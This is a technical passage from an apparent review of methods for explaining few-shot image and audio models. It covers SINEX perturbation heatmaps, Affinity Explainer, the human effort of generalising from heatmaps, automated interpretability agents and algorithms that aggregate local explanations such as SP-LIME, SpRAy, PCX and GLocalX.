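On the birds, hiding one segment scored .95 on insertion and .19 on deletion, against .89 and .55 for Grad-CAM and .78 and .60 for LRP. The .06 lead over Grad-CAM in insertion probably means little. While choosing settings for SINEXC, Fedele and colleagues measured an insertion score of .96 on the birds, but the same settings produced .85 in the main comparison, a difference of .11. The .36 gap in deletion is much harder to attribute to chance.

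Fedele and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last layer of the encoder and LRP to the whole encoder, so neither method covered the distance layer. They therefore decline to call the two methods "proper baselines" and treat the comparison as a check on whether the encoder emphasises the same features as the final score. The encoder often emphasises different ones. On AudioMNIST, the similarity score was 0.4 when only the tenth of the pixels that Grad-CAM had ranked lowest was missing, and restoring those pixels raised it to 1.

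The deletion test also favours SINEX, because both measure what happens when parts of an image are blanked out. Both therefore give the network images unlike any it was trained on. Fedele and colleagues argue that a network built for unfamiliar classes should handle such images better than most, but they concede that nothing guarantees it. A photograph of an unknown bird species is much less strange than a photograph of a bird with half its pixels painted grey.

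SINEX's results are weakest on Omniglot, where the one-segment version's insertion score of .42 was its lowest on any dataset. LRP scored .49, although Fedele and colleagues write that SINEX outperforms both rivals there. They attribute the low score to the images, which are black strokes on white. After the first few insertions the image is still almost entirely white, and the network needs many more black pixels before it recognises a character. The deletion score of .14 is among the best in the table, so the heatmaps do seem to find the strokes that matter. LRP's higher insertion score is weak evidence that its explanations are better, since it marked the white pixels around the character as important and the character itself as neutral. On ESC-50, LRP beat SINEX on deletion, perhaps because important pixels are scattered across the spectrogram and SINEX can only score whole segments.

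Insertion and deletion scores depend on the network's performance as well as on the explainer. In a further test on FiftyWords, Fedele and colleagues moved the word outline in the support image by 20 pixels along both axes without retraining the network. When the outline moved down, the mean similarity to a query of the same class fell from 0.90 to 0.81. When it moved up and to the right, the mean fell to 0.17. The deletion score then improved from 0.15 to 0.12 because a curve that starts near zero can enclose only a small area, even though SINEX was no better at finding the important segments.

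### What a mean over 150 tasks measures

A deletion score of .19 on the birds means that, on average, removing the pixels SINEX ranked highest made the similarity score drop sharply early on. This is fairly good evidence that the explanations are faithful within each task, but it doesn't show what those pixels had in common. SINEX could score .95 and .19 both on a network that matches birds by colour and on one that matches them by the shape of the bill. The mean rates the explainer over 150 tasks, and a description of the network would have to come from the contents of the heatmaps, which the averaging leaves out.

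Fedele and colleagues took one step towards describing the networks themselves. They ran 300 further tasks on each of three datasets, half of them misclassified, and tested segments with positive and negative contributions separately. On correctly classified bird tasks, inserting only the positive segments into an empty picture gave an area of .958, while inserting only the negative ones gave .104. On misclassified tasks the figures were .892 and .155. They conclude that positive segments have an effect on their own, whereas negative segments matter only when positive ones are present. A developer would therefore retrain on the features behind misleading positive segments and not worry much about the negative ones.

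The result holds over many tasks, so it is broader than any heatmap, but part of it follows from the set-up. A segment counts as negative if the score rises when SINEX hides it. An empty picture already scores close to zero, so adding negative segments to it can barely lower the score. The finding also applies equally to a network that matches by colour and one that matches by shape.

### The red plumage

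In the best-known result of these experiments, from the task with the grosbeak and the tanager, SINEX coloured the grosbeak's red breast and the tanager's red body most strongly. Fedele and colleagues concluded that the network recognises the grosbeak mainly by its red breast and might confuse it with the tanager, which is red all over. They show a second task in which the network makes this mistake, predicting "summer tanager" when the grosbeak in the support photograph is far away and half hidden by leaves and the tanager fills the foreground. The tanager's heatmap again shows the red areas as decisive.

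This diagnosis is plausible, and it led to concrete suggestions, such as masking colours during training and rotating the photographs so that the network does not tie a class to one region of the image. The evidence that it holds generally is weaker, because Fedele and colleagues illustrate it with two tasks and do not count how often red areas decide the answer. Hiding a segment also removes its colour, shape and texture together, so the heatmap is compatible with a network that responds to a patch of a certain outline in the middle of a bird. Isolating the colour would require repainting the breast brown without changing its outline or shading, then checking whether the score drops as much as when the segment is hidden.

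*Explaining Siamese Networks in Few-Shot Learning for Audio Data* presented the first version of SINEX in 2022, which hid everything except one segment. It appeared to show that the networks relied on silent parts of the recordings, and the paper reported this as an error by the networks. The problem disappeared in the 2024 experiments, which hid only one segment at a time, so the apparent error was at least partly due to how the explainer hid segments.

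The scores in the table favour the newer version by a wide margin. On the birds, hiding all but one segment gave a deletion score of .86, which means that removing the pixels ranked most important hardly affected the similarity until near the end. Fedele and colleagues suspect that hiding all but one segment removes so much at each step that all segments look equally important. With only one of 56 segments visible on a grey canvas, the network has very little to compare.

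### Relation Networks

A perturbation method can be applied to a Relation Network, even though the network learns its comparison, because the method needs only the scores before and after a change. Fedele's 2026 thesis extends the idea behind SINEX to this architecture with an explainer called RENEX. SINEX attributes similarity to regions that support or contradict a match, while RENEX explains how the interaction between query and support examples affects the relation score.

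Fedele reports that SINEX and RENEX gave more faithful explanations than Grad-CAM, LRP and his adapted versions of LIME and Integrated Gradients. This comparison partly answers the complaint about unequal baselines in the 2024 experiments, because the two adapted methods had access to the stage that produces the score. The adapted Integrated Gradients also confirms that a gradient method need not stop at the encoder.

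### Reading the comparison directly

Some few-shot models compute comparisons so detailed that an explainer can use them directly, without hiding parts of the input. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (De Marinis, Kaymak and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to few-shot segmentation, the task of marking every pixel of a query image that belongs to a class, such as "cat". Each image in the support set comes with a mask marking the object, and these masks are the model's only definition of the class. Many of these models compute a matching score σ(q, s) for every position q in the query and every position s in the support images.

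Affinity Explainer turns these scores into a heatmap of the support images. It first converts the scores of each query position into shares that add up to 1 over the support set:

p(q, s) = exp(σ(q, s)) / Σₛ′ exp(σ(q, s′)).

It then divides each share by the total that the support position receives from the whole query:

A(q, s) = p(q, s) / Σ_q′ p(q′, s).

The last steps average A over the query region of interest, usually the area the model marked, and over the layers where the model compares features. Support positions outside the mask get a negative sign.

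The division prevents support positions that match every query position from dominating the heatmap. Suppose a query has only two positions, one on the cat and one on the sofa, and a support position receives a share of 0.8 from each. Its attribution for the cat is 0.8/1.6 = 0.5, an even split. If the share from the sofa is only 0.2, the attribution for the cat rises to 0.8/1.0 = 0.8.

De Marinis and colleagues tested the explainer by perturbation, although the explainer itself perturbs nothing. They kept the 1% of support pixels with the highest attribution, set the rest to zero and measured how much accuracy the model lost. Accuracy is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes on a scale up to 100. If the heatmap is good, the model should lose little accuracy. As a control, they used the support mask with a little random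 noise added, which does not depend on what the model computes. The table shows the points lost on Pascal-5ⁱ, a standard collection of photographs, with one support image per task. XRAI is a gradient method that scores whole regions, and a dash means that De Marinis and colleagues could not apply XRAI to the model.

| Segmentation model | Random order | Noisy mask | LIME | XRAI | Affinity Explainer |
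|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCAMA | 48.7 | 33.6 | 32.6 | 37.5 | 20.2 |
| DMTNet | 35.8 | 31.0 | 18.9 | 20.6 | 16.3 |
| INSID3 | 60.4 | 45.3 | 48.1 | – | 33.0 |
| SANSA | 72.6 | 56.6 | 64.4 | 43.7 | 37.9 |
| GF-SAM | 40.8 | 11.4 | 44.5 | – | 34.7 |
| Matcher | 51.5 | 28.4 | 43.8 | – | 41.6 |

Affinity Explainer lost the least accuracy on the first four models. Its lead was large on DCAMA and modest on DMTNet, where LIME came close. The noisy mask serves as a control, because an explainer that cannot beat a copy of the mask adds nothing to what the user supplied. On DCAMA the noisy mask beat XRAI, and a plain gradient heatmap lost 50.1 points, slightly more than a random order. Measured by the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, Affinity Explainer came first in only five of eight combinations of model and dataset, and the noisy mask came first in the other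 three.

The noisy mask also clearly outperforms Affinity Explainer on GF-SAM and Matcher. These two models use the matching scores only to place a few marker points on the query, and a separate segmentation model then outlines the object around them. De Marinis and colleagues interpret Affinity Explainer's poor result as a sign that the matching stage does not decide the outcome in these models, although the result alone could equally mean that the explainer is bad. They also lowered the strongest half of the matching scores inside the mask. GF-SAM and Matcher lost 31% and 24% of their accuracy, while DCAMA and INSID3 lost 58% and 83%, which supports their interpretation. Affinity Explainer thus covers the comparison but not what the model does afterwards, which is the opposite limitation to that of the encoder-only methods.

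Its tests are also narrower than those of SINEX in one respect, because every task had a single class. The heatmaps therefore could not show why a model chose "cat" over "dog". They can show which of several support images a prediction relied on, because the shares are calculated across all the images together. In one failed DCAMA task, De Marinis and colleagues compared the heatmap for the area the model had marked with the heatmap for the correct area, and found which part of the support object had produced the false matches. Restricting the mask to the part that resembled the query reduced the error in that task.

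## What people must do to combine explanations

SINEX explains single tasks, and extending its explanations to the whole network takes what Fedele and colleagues call "human examination". Their hypothetical example is a camera system that watches a railway for intruders. Suppose it makes mistakes at night, and the heatmaps for these mistakes mark shadows in the sky area of the picture. Someone who notices this may decide that the system is not safe to deploy. The example leaves out most of the work. A person has to choose the tasks, read their heatmaps, name what they have in common, look for exceptions and work out how far the pattern extends.

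### From heatmaps to a general statement

The choice of tasks limits what a reader can find. A developer who looks only at the night-time mistakes can't tell whether shadows mislead the system or whether it relies on shadows in every picture, including those it gets right. A reader could sample both correct and incorrect tasks, as Fedele and colleagues did when they compared positive and negative segments, drawing thirty of each for every test class. But half of such a sample is mistakes, while the bird network fails in only about 28% of tasks. A pattern that occurs in 80% of the failures and 20% of the successes would therefore occur in half the sample but in only 37% of ordinary tasks.

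The reader then has to put the heatmaps into words. After looking at explanations for environmental sounds, Fedele thought that the decay between sound events plays a big role, especially when the events repeat often. SINEX had marked regions of a spectrogram, and Fedele described them as "decay". Another listener might have called the same regions "background noise". The two descriptions lead to different predictions. If the network relies on decay, making a dog's bark fade faster should change the score, but replacing the noise behind the bark should not.

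Exceptions can change how an explanation should be worded. In one FiftyWords task, Fedele and colleagues attribute a correct match with word 35 to a rapid up-down-up movement in its outline. The match scored 0.91, just ahead of word 5 with 0.90. In another task the network mistook word 35 for word 5, and they again point to an up-down-up movement, but in the example of word 5. Someone who had read only the first task might have written that the network recognises word 35 by this movement. Both tasks fit a broader description, that the network matches the movement wherever it occurs. This description is also more useful for a few-shot learner because it could apply to words the network has never seen. A reader could test it by looking for tasks in which both outlines contain the movement but the score is low.

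The number of tasks a person needs to read depends on how rare the exceptions are. If a share q of all tasks are exceptions, the chance of seeing none in n random tasks is (1 − q)ⁿ. When one task in ten is an exception, a person who reads ten tasks has a 35% chance of missing them all. She needs to read 29 tasks to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if one task in a hundred is an exception. The formula applies only to tasks drawn at random, not to tasks she picked because they looked interesting.

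Summary statistics can help a reader decide where to look. In the FiftyWords test, shifting the outline up and to the left reduced the mean similarity to 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.47. Scores between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above 0.50, so most of them must have been close to 0 or 1. The shift therefore destroyed the match in about half the tasks and left it nearly intact in the others. The reader could compare heatmaps from the two groups, starting with whether the failures all come from the same words.

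### The cost of reading

Computing the heatmaps takes little time by comparison. The estimate of about a day for all 89,700 pairs of bird photographs assumes that each task takes 0.08 minutes. Fedele and colleagues list this time among means over 150 tasks and do not explicitly say that it is per task, but their other figures make this very likely.

If every photograph has 56 segments, like the one shown in the paper, basic SINEX runs the network about 285 times per task and takes 4.8 seconds. The coalition variant runs it about 56,000 times and takes 78 seconds. Each extra run therefore takes about 1.3 milliseconds, which is plausible. If the times were totals for all 150 tasks, each extra run would take less than 9 microseconds, far too little for a network of this size. The same table lists 10⁻⁸ minutes (0.6 microseconds) for Grad-CAM, which needs a forward and a backward pass, so that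 figure must be an error.

By this estimate, running the network takes about 0.4 of the 4.8 seconds. Most of the rest is probably spent cutting the five photographs into segments. Each photograph needs to be cut only once, however many queries it is used with, so a program that stored the segments could process all 89,700 pairs in roughly two hours.

A person who spends 30 seconds on each pair, looking at both photographs and the heatmap and writing a note, would need about 750 hours, or nearly 19 forty-hour weeks, to review them all. Nobody has to do that, because they can review a random sample of 299 pairs in two and a half hours.

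A reader may notice only after 200 heatmaps that the colour of the query matters. If her earlier notes don't mention it, she has to spend more hours going through those heatmaps again. She also needs to test her final description on a fresh sample, since she based it on the first one. A second reader who has not heard the description could check whether other people see the same pattern, but this would double the work. Algorithms can select which examples to show, but someone still has to interpret them.

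### The frequencies of men's and women's voices

The speaker-recognition experiments produced a general statement of this kind, but two publications give opposite versions of it. In his 2023 outline, Fedele writes that the network recognises women's recordings mainly by medium-high frequencies, and that its mistakes on them come mainly from the very bottom of the range. He reports the reverse for men. In 2024, after analysing "several" tasks, Fedele and colleagues write that correct classifications of male and female speakers depend on medium-high and low frequencies "respectively", which assigns medium-high frequencies to men and low frequencies to women.

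The simplest explanation is that someone swapped two words, and an example in the 2024 paper supports this. In the example, the network mistakes a woman's recording for a man's. Fedele and colleagues attribute the error to too much reliance on low frequencies in the woman's support recording and on higher frequencies in the man's. This matches the 2023 outline, whereas the 2024 sentence attributes such mistakes to the opposite ends of the range.

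The change of method could also have reversed the result. The 2022 study by Fedele, Guidotti and Pedreschi, as summarised in the 2023 outline, kept one segment and silenced the rest. The 2024 experiments mostly did the reverse. As Fedele and colleagues describe the procedure, both versions subtract the new score from the original one. In the invented grosbeak example, where the original score is 0.81, this works when SINEX hides one segment. But when only one segment is visible, the score is 0.73 for the breast, a difference of 0.08, and 0.05 for the leaves, a difference of 0.76. The leaves therefore come out as far more important than the breast.

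If the software followed this formula literally, the older heatmaps would tend to rank segments in the wrong order, which might also explain why they marked silence as important. The published scores are consistent with this. A good explainer scores higher on insertion than on deletion, while a random order scores the same on both on average. The older version scored higher on deletion than on insertion on four of the five datasets, most clearly on the birds. Weighting by size may have contributed, since it favours large areas of background.

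A wording mistake is the more likely explanation, because the heatmap for the woman whom the network mistook for a man comes from the newer method and still fits the 2023 description. But this is weak evidence, since it is only one heatmap.

Both versions of the 2024 claim have a more serious problem. The five test speakers are one woman and four men, so every 5-way task includes the same woman. A person could examine a thousand of these tasks without learning whether the pattern holds for other women or is peculiar to her voice. AudioMNIST has 12 women and 48 men. Twelve networks, each trained without a different group of five speakers, could test all 60. The result would then describe what this kind of training tends to produce, rather than what one network does.

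"Medium-high" is also too vague to check. Kathiresan gives an average voice pitch of 131 hertz for men and 220 for women. If Fedele and colleagues used the default frequency range of their audio software, both pitches fall in the lowest tenth of their spectrograms. The network may respond to pitch when it uses low frequencies, but when it uses medium-high ones it must respond to something else, such as overtones or the hiss of the "s" in "six".

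Ferragne, Gendrot and Pellegrini masked frequency bands and measured the drop in accuracy to find which frequencies matter for classifying speakers and comparing voices. The same approach could settle the disagreement between the two publications. An analyst would silence the same band, with limits fixed in hertz, in every support recording, then measure the percentage of correct answers the network loses for women and for men. These two percentages would replace an impression from heatmaps, and anyone with the network could repeat the measurement.

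### How well people generalise from explanations

Fedele and colleagues list as future work an experiment in which people use SINEX to help them make decisions. The closest evidence comes from studies of conventional models, not few-shot learners.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied how people without technical training form a picture of a whole model from local explanations. They showed SHAP values in a spreadsheet-like display to 40 participants in moderated sessions and 107 recruited online. Participants felt they understood the model, but less so once the researchers examined their understanding. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, which people also show when they believe they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it.

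SHAP values in a table are easier to combine than SINEX heatmaps because each column means the same thing in every row. It is unknown whether a reader of bird heatmaps would be equally overconfident.

Asking people to predict a model's answers is a stricter test than asking whether they understand the model. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), 1,150 participants studied images together with a classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for new images. The heatmaps helped when the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, and when it sorted leaves by features that an untrained person would not know. They did not help with easily confused categories from a large photo collection.

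The same study found that faithfulness measures poorly predicted how much a method helped people. We therefore can't tell from SINEX's good deletion score on the birds whether its heatmaps would help anyone predict the network's next answer. For a few-shot learner, a fair version of the test would use new support sets as well as new queries. A person who had learned only that the network relies on red breasts might predict correctly with the grosbeak but fail with five brown sparrows.

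*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data. Participants predicted a model's answers to new inputs, or to changed versions of inputs they had already seen. Most methods gave no clear benefit, but LIME helped with tabular data, and explanations based on similar examples helped people predict the effect of a change. Participants' ratings of an explanation did not indicate whether it improved their predictions, so asking readers which heatmaps they find helpful is a poor substitute for testing how well they predict the model's answers.

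People may also miss a pattern they are not looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on artificial signals, so they knew which signal each model used. They tested whether attributions, concept-based explanations and lists of influential training examples could reveal the signal to someone who did not know what it was. The methods were ineffective, particularly for signals that are hard to see in a heatmap, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a signal that the model did not use.

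Red plumage is easy to see and name, so Fedele and colleagues had a good chance of noticing that the bird network relied on it. If the network also relied on how sharp the background was, the heatmap might mark the leaves, and a reader would have little reason to suspect that focus mattered.

### Automated readers

Some researchers have used language models for this work, since they can propose a pattern, design an experiment and revise the pattern based on the result. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built the *FIND* benchmark to test this ability. It consists of functions whose behaviour is known in advance, and a language model has to describe each one by trying inputs and observing outputs. The best descriptions captured the overall behaviour but tended to miss local details, such as a small range of inputs where the function behaves differently. The models failed to describe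 almost half of the functions accurately. For a few-shot learner, the missed detail could be the group of tasks in which a colour rule stops working.

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to vision models in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. Their system, MAIA, gives a language model that can also read images tools for finding, generating and editing them. To explain a unit inside a network, MAIA starts with the images that activate it most. If these all show dogs in the snow, it can generate images of dogs on grass and images of snow without dogs, then run the network on both to see which feature keeps the unit active. On artificial units with known behaviour, its descriptions were comparable to those of human experts. MAIA also helped reduce a classifier's reliance on misleading features and find inputs a classifier was likely to get wrong.

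MAIA automates preparing pictures, running the model and recording results, but it still needed human supervision because it sometimes looked for evidence that confirmed its first hypothesis or drew conclusions from too few examples. Five successful trials in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, by the same calculation as for the human reader. Newer language models may make these mistakes less often than the one MAIA used.

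In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce such errors with an agent that checks its own conclusions. When its description does not match the model's behaviour, the agent runs another round of experiments. They tested it on 130 models built to depend on known visual attributes, and the additional rounds improved its results. Knowing the attributes in advance made it possible to score the agent, but it may do worse at finding attributes that nobody has thought of.

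These agents worked with single images, but to explain a few-shot learner they would have to vary the query and the support set together. If an agent tested the invented network that matches photographs by colour and repainted the red breast brown, the score would fall for red queries and rise for brown ones. The agent would discover the rule only if it also changed the query, and it would still have to check that its image editor had changed only the colour.

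## Algorithms that combine local explanations

MAIA and its successors run new experiments to find out what a model does. Other algorithms take local explanations already computed for many inputs and condense them into a summary short enough to read in one sitting. Some select a few explanations to show, while others average them, group them or merge them into rules. Researchers developed all of these methods on ordinary classifiers, and each would need to be extended to work on few-shot tasks.

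### Picking a few explanations to read

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and an algorithm for choosing which of its explanations to show, called SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick"). If a person will read at most B explanations, SP-LIME looks for the B that together contain as many of the important features as possible.

It begins by explaining every input. If the model classifies texts, the features are words, and LIME gives each word in a document a weight. SP-LIME enters the absolute values of these weights in a table W, with one row per document and one column per word. The importance of word j is

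Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ),

so a word that matters in many documents gets a high value. The coverage of a set V of documents is

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ · [some document i in V has Wᵢⱼ > 0],

where the square bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is not. Each word therefore counts once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it. No known method finds the best set quickly for large collections, so SP-LIME adds one document at a time, always the one that increases coverage most. This is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

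In an invented example with four newsgroup posts, all weights equal 1. The explanations of posts A and B contain "Posting" and "Host", that of C contains "Posting" and "God", and that of D contains "God" and "Bible". "Posting" has an importance of √3, about 1.73, "Host" and "God" have 1.41 each, and "Bible" has 1. Posts A, B and C share the highest coverage, 3.15. If SP-LIME picks A first, B would add nothing, C would add 1.41 and D would add 2.41. With a budget of two posts, the reader therefore sees A and D, whose explanations together contain all four words.

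Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME on people recruited online who had no training in machine learning. Participants compared two classifiers that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One relied on headers and authors' names, and scored 94.0% on test posts but only 57.3% on web pages about religion. The other, trained on posts with many of these words removed, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Anyone judging by the test posts alone would have picked the worse classifier. Participants saw six explanations of up to six words each and judged which classifier would do better in the real world. With randomly chosen explanations, 75% got it right, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), and SP-LIME raised this share substantially.

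Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation. They trained pairs of random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote, on data with ten misleading features. The two forests in a pair were almost equally accurate on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on test data. A simulated user distrusted any misleading feature that appeared in the explanations. SP-LIME helped this user most when the user could see only a few examples. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) applied the same selection procedure to explanations written as rules. On two tabular datasets, the procedure greatly increased the share of inputs that the chosen rules covered, without making the rules less precise.

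SP-LIME leaves readers to combine the explanations themselves, and choosing the better of two classifiers is easier than describing what one of them does. SP-LIME also needs features that recur across inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues left images for future work because a segment of one picture has no counterpart in another, and they suggested comparing segments by properties such as colour histograms. With SINEX, a column of the table could then stand for "mostly red segment". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* lists the computation needed to explain every input as a major drawback, but this would be manageable for a Siamese network, since all pairs of the 300 bird photographs take a day at most.

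Using absolute values causes a less obvious problem. In the invented colour-matching network, a red patch's contributions of +0.4 (red query) and −0.4 (brown query) both become 0.4 in the same column. Once the algorithm has picked one of these explanations, the other adds no coverage, so the reader sees only half of the rule and may conclude that red always helps or that it always hurts. With separate columns for positive and negative contributions, SP-LIME would show one example of each kind, and a reader who also saw the two queries would have a fair chance of working out the rule.

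### Averaging over a dataset

Local explanations can be averaged in several ways, which can rank the features differently. In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) compared four of them on text classifiers. They used Anchor, a method that randomly replaces words in a document and calls a word an anchor if keeping it nearly always keeps the classifier's answer the same. For each word, they counted how often it was an anchor (A⁺) and how often it occurred without being one (A⁻).

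SP-LIME's importance measure becomes √A⁺ here. An alternative is the share of a word's occurrences in which it is an anchor. A third, which Mor and colleagues proposed, allows for false anchors:

q(w) = (1/α) · A⁺(w)/ΣA⁺ − (1/α − 1) · A⁻(w)/ΣA⁻,

where the sums run over all words and α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine. The table applies the three measures to invented counts for three words, with α = 0.5.

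| Word | Occurrences | Times an anchor | √A⁺ | Share of occurrences | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 10,000 | 400 | 20.0 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| "Christmas" | 200 | 150 | 12.2 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| "heirloom" | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.004 |

The square root ranks "the" first because the word is so common that the explainer's occasional errors add up. The share ranks "heirloom" first because of a single occurrence, and the third measure ranks "Christmas" first.

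Mor and colleagues judged the rankings by deleting the top words from the documents and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On Amazon reviews of toys and games, "Christmas" was among the words that contributed most to the model classifying a review as spam. In a few seconds, their algorithm produced a list that outperformed the lists that the plain sum and the plain average produced in ten minutes. They also report that van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas found in 2019 that the share worked best, among several measures, for classifiers with two classes. An average of attributions therefore depends on the formula as well as the model, and deletion tests are one way to choose between formulas.

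An average can also cover only part of the dataset. *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions* (Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura, 2019) explains a prediction by averaging the attributions of the ten training examples that influenced it most, giving more weight to the more influential ones. The paper tests this on five tabular datasets and four models, using SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and measures the share of features in a small decision tree that the explanations recovered. Averaging improved the result in 36 of 40 comparisons and made it worse in three. In one comparison, on data about *Titanic* passengers, recovery rose from 63% to 88%.

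But the decision tree is a separate model. A higher score means the explanations moved closer to the features the tree uses, and the network may have used different ones. Averaging also makes the explanations of different inputs more alike, which probably raises the score by itself, since the tree's list of features is the same for every input.

A more elaborate scheme comes from federated learning, in which several organisations, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, combine the clients' explanations as follows:

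1. Each client trains a simple substitute model to imitate the shared one on its own data, and computes attributions from the substitute.
2. It takes their absolute values, scales them to add up to 1 and averages them over its examples, separately for each class.
3. It keeps only the largest values, adds a little noise to protect privacy and sends the result to a server.
4. For every feature, the server takes the median over the clients. It returns these medians as a common profile, and further training pulls each client's explanations towards it.

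Wasif and colleagues tried this with eight clients on six collections of images, texts and tables. They measured disagreement as the average divergence between a client's profile and the common one, where 0 means they are identical. On handwritten digits distributed unevenly among the clients, disagreement was 0.076, compared with 0.110 when each client explained the model independently. Explanations also did better on the insertion and deletion tests, and the model was as accurate as under standard federated training. The benefit varied widely. Disagreement fell from 0.302 to 0.009 with evenly distributed news articles, but only from 0.028 to 0.027 with unevenly distributed colour photographs.

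Since the fourth step trains the explanations to agree, their agreement is weak evidence that the shared model relies on the same features everywhere. In a test without this training, disagreement rose only from 0.084 to 0.093, so most of the agreement does not seem to depend on the training. Taking the median can also suppress minority behaviour, a fault Wasif and colleagues criticise in earlier methods. If the model relies heavily on a feature for three of the eight clients' data but not for the other five, the median for that feature can be zero.

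For a few-shot learner, tasks would take the place of clients. A profile for each class would be of little use because later tasks have different classes, but one profile could cover pairs that the network matches and another could cover pairs that it does not. The images would also have to line up, as centred digits do, so photographs of birds would be unsuitable. Because the second step removes the sign of each contribution, a profile could not show that a red patch helps some matches and hurts others.

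### Sorting heatmaps into groups

An average works best when the model does much the same thing every time. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues designed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) for models that switch between strategies. They described it in 2019 in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues.

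SpRAy computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and links each one to those it most resembles. The links form a network, and heatmaps that belong to the same strategy should be closely connected in it. To find out how many such groups there are, SpRAy uses the matrix

L = D − A,

where A records which heatmaps are linked and D how many links each of them has. This matrix has one eigenvalue of zero for every completely separate group, and eigenvalues close to zero for groups with few links between them. If four eigenvalues are very small and the fifth is clearly larger, there are probably four groups. A person then looks at a few images from each.

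Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier that had learned to recognise horses from a standard collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a line of text in a corner naming the archive they came from. SpRAy found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and its rider, and in another on hurdles and other things that go with riding. In the other two, it relied on the tag. When the researchers removed the tag from one of these pictures, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, it classified the car as a horse. The experiment was needed to confirm the finding, because a group of similar heatmaps only suggests what to test.

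Averaging could easily have hidden the tag. If the tag contributes 0.9 in a fifth of the pictures and nothing in the others, its mean is 0.18, the same as for a feature that contributes 0.18 every time. Sorting separates these two cases. It would also separate the +0.4 and −0.4 heatmaps of the colour-matching network, provided they keep their original scale and sign. Someone who looked up the queries would find red birds in one group and brown birds in the other.

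SpRAy split the tag into two groups because it appeared in both upright and wide photographs. SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so a tag that ends up in a different place after resizing looks like a different strategy. This did little harm with a tag that is always near an edge, but a bird's breast can be almost anywhere in the picture, so SpRAy might divide a single colour rule into dozens of groups.

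Two later methods avoid this by comparing which internal features a network uses instead of where they are in the image. Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) in 2023. CRP runs LRP through one channel of a hidden layer at a time and produces a relevance score and a heatmap for each channel. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image. CRP also collects the images in which each channel mattered most, so that a person can try to name what the channel detects.

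Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues built on this in 2024 with PCX, short for prototypical concept-based explanations. For every training image of a class, PCX lists the relevance of each channel in a layer. It then fits a small number of bell-shaped clusters to these lists and treats the centre of each cluster as a typical strategy, illustrated by the real images closest to it. A new prediction far from every centre is suspicious. Dreyer and colleagues used PCX to find misleading features, faulty data and unfamiliar kinds of image in three collections, including the source of Fedele and colleagues' bird photographs.

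Of the methods that work on heatmaps, PCX may be the easiest to adapt. A Siamese network processes both photographs with the same encoder, so a channel that responds to red plumage in the query also responds to it in the support photograph. An analyst could trace the similarity score back to the channels for both photographs, then cluster pairs of photographs instead of single images. One cluster might contain the pairs in which the "red" channel contributes to the score in both photographs. The analyst would have to extend LRP to the distance layer and group the pairs by outcome, such as match and no match, where PCX groups images by class. A channel can respond to several unrelated things, though, so it will not always have a clear name.

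### Merging rules

None of these summaries can make predictions. In *GLocalX*, Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) object that the global explanations derived from LIME are "just a set of numbers" and cannot replace the model. Their method returns a list of rules, which anyone can apply to new cases to compare the results with the model's answers. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) sketched the idea earlier. It proposed merging local rules step by step into a tree, then choosing from the tree a short, faithful set that covers them all.

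GLocalX takes its local rules from an explainer called LORE, which generates artificial neighbours of an input, fits a small decision tree to the model's answers and turns one path through the tree into a rule. A rule for a loan application might be "age at least 25, unemployed, amount at most 10,000: deny". Each rule starts out as a set of its own, and GLocalX merges these sets two at a time, beginning with the most similar. The similarity of sets E₁ and E₂ is

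|cov(E₁) ∩ cov(E₂)| / |cov(E₁) ∪ cov(E₂)|,

where cov(E) stands for the records that meet the conditions of at least one rule in E. If one rule covers 40 applicants, another covers 60 and 30 applicants are covered by both, the similarity is 30/70, or 0.43. The outcome plays no part in this, so a "deny" rule and an "accept" rule for the same applicants count as very similar.

If two rules cover the same record and agree on the outcome, GLocalX joins them. For a feature that occurs in both rules, it widens the range to include both conditions, and it drops any feature that occurs in only one. Setzu and colleagues give these two rules:

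- age at least 50, office clerk: deny
- age at least 40, office clerk, amount above 5,000: deny

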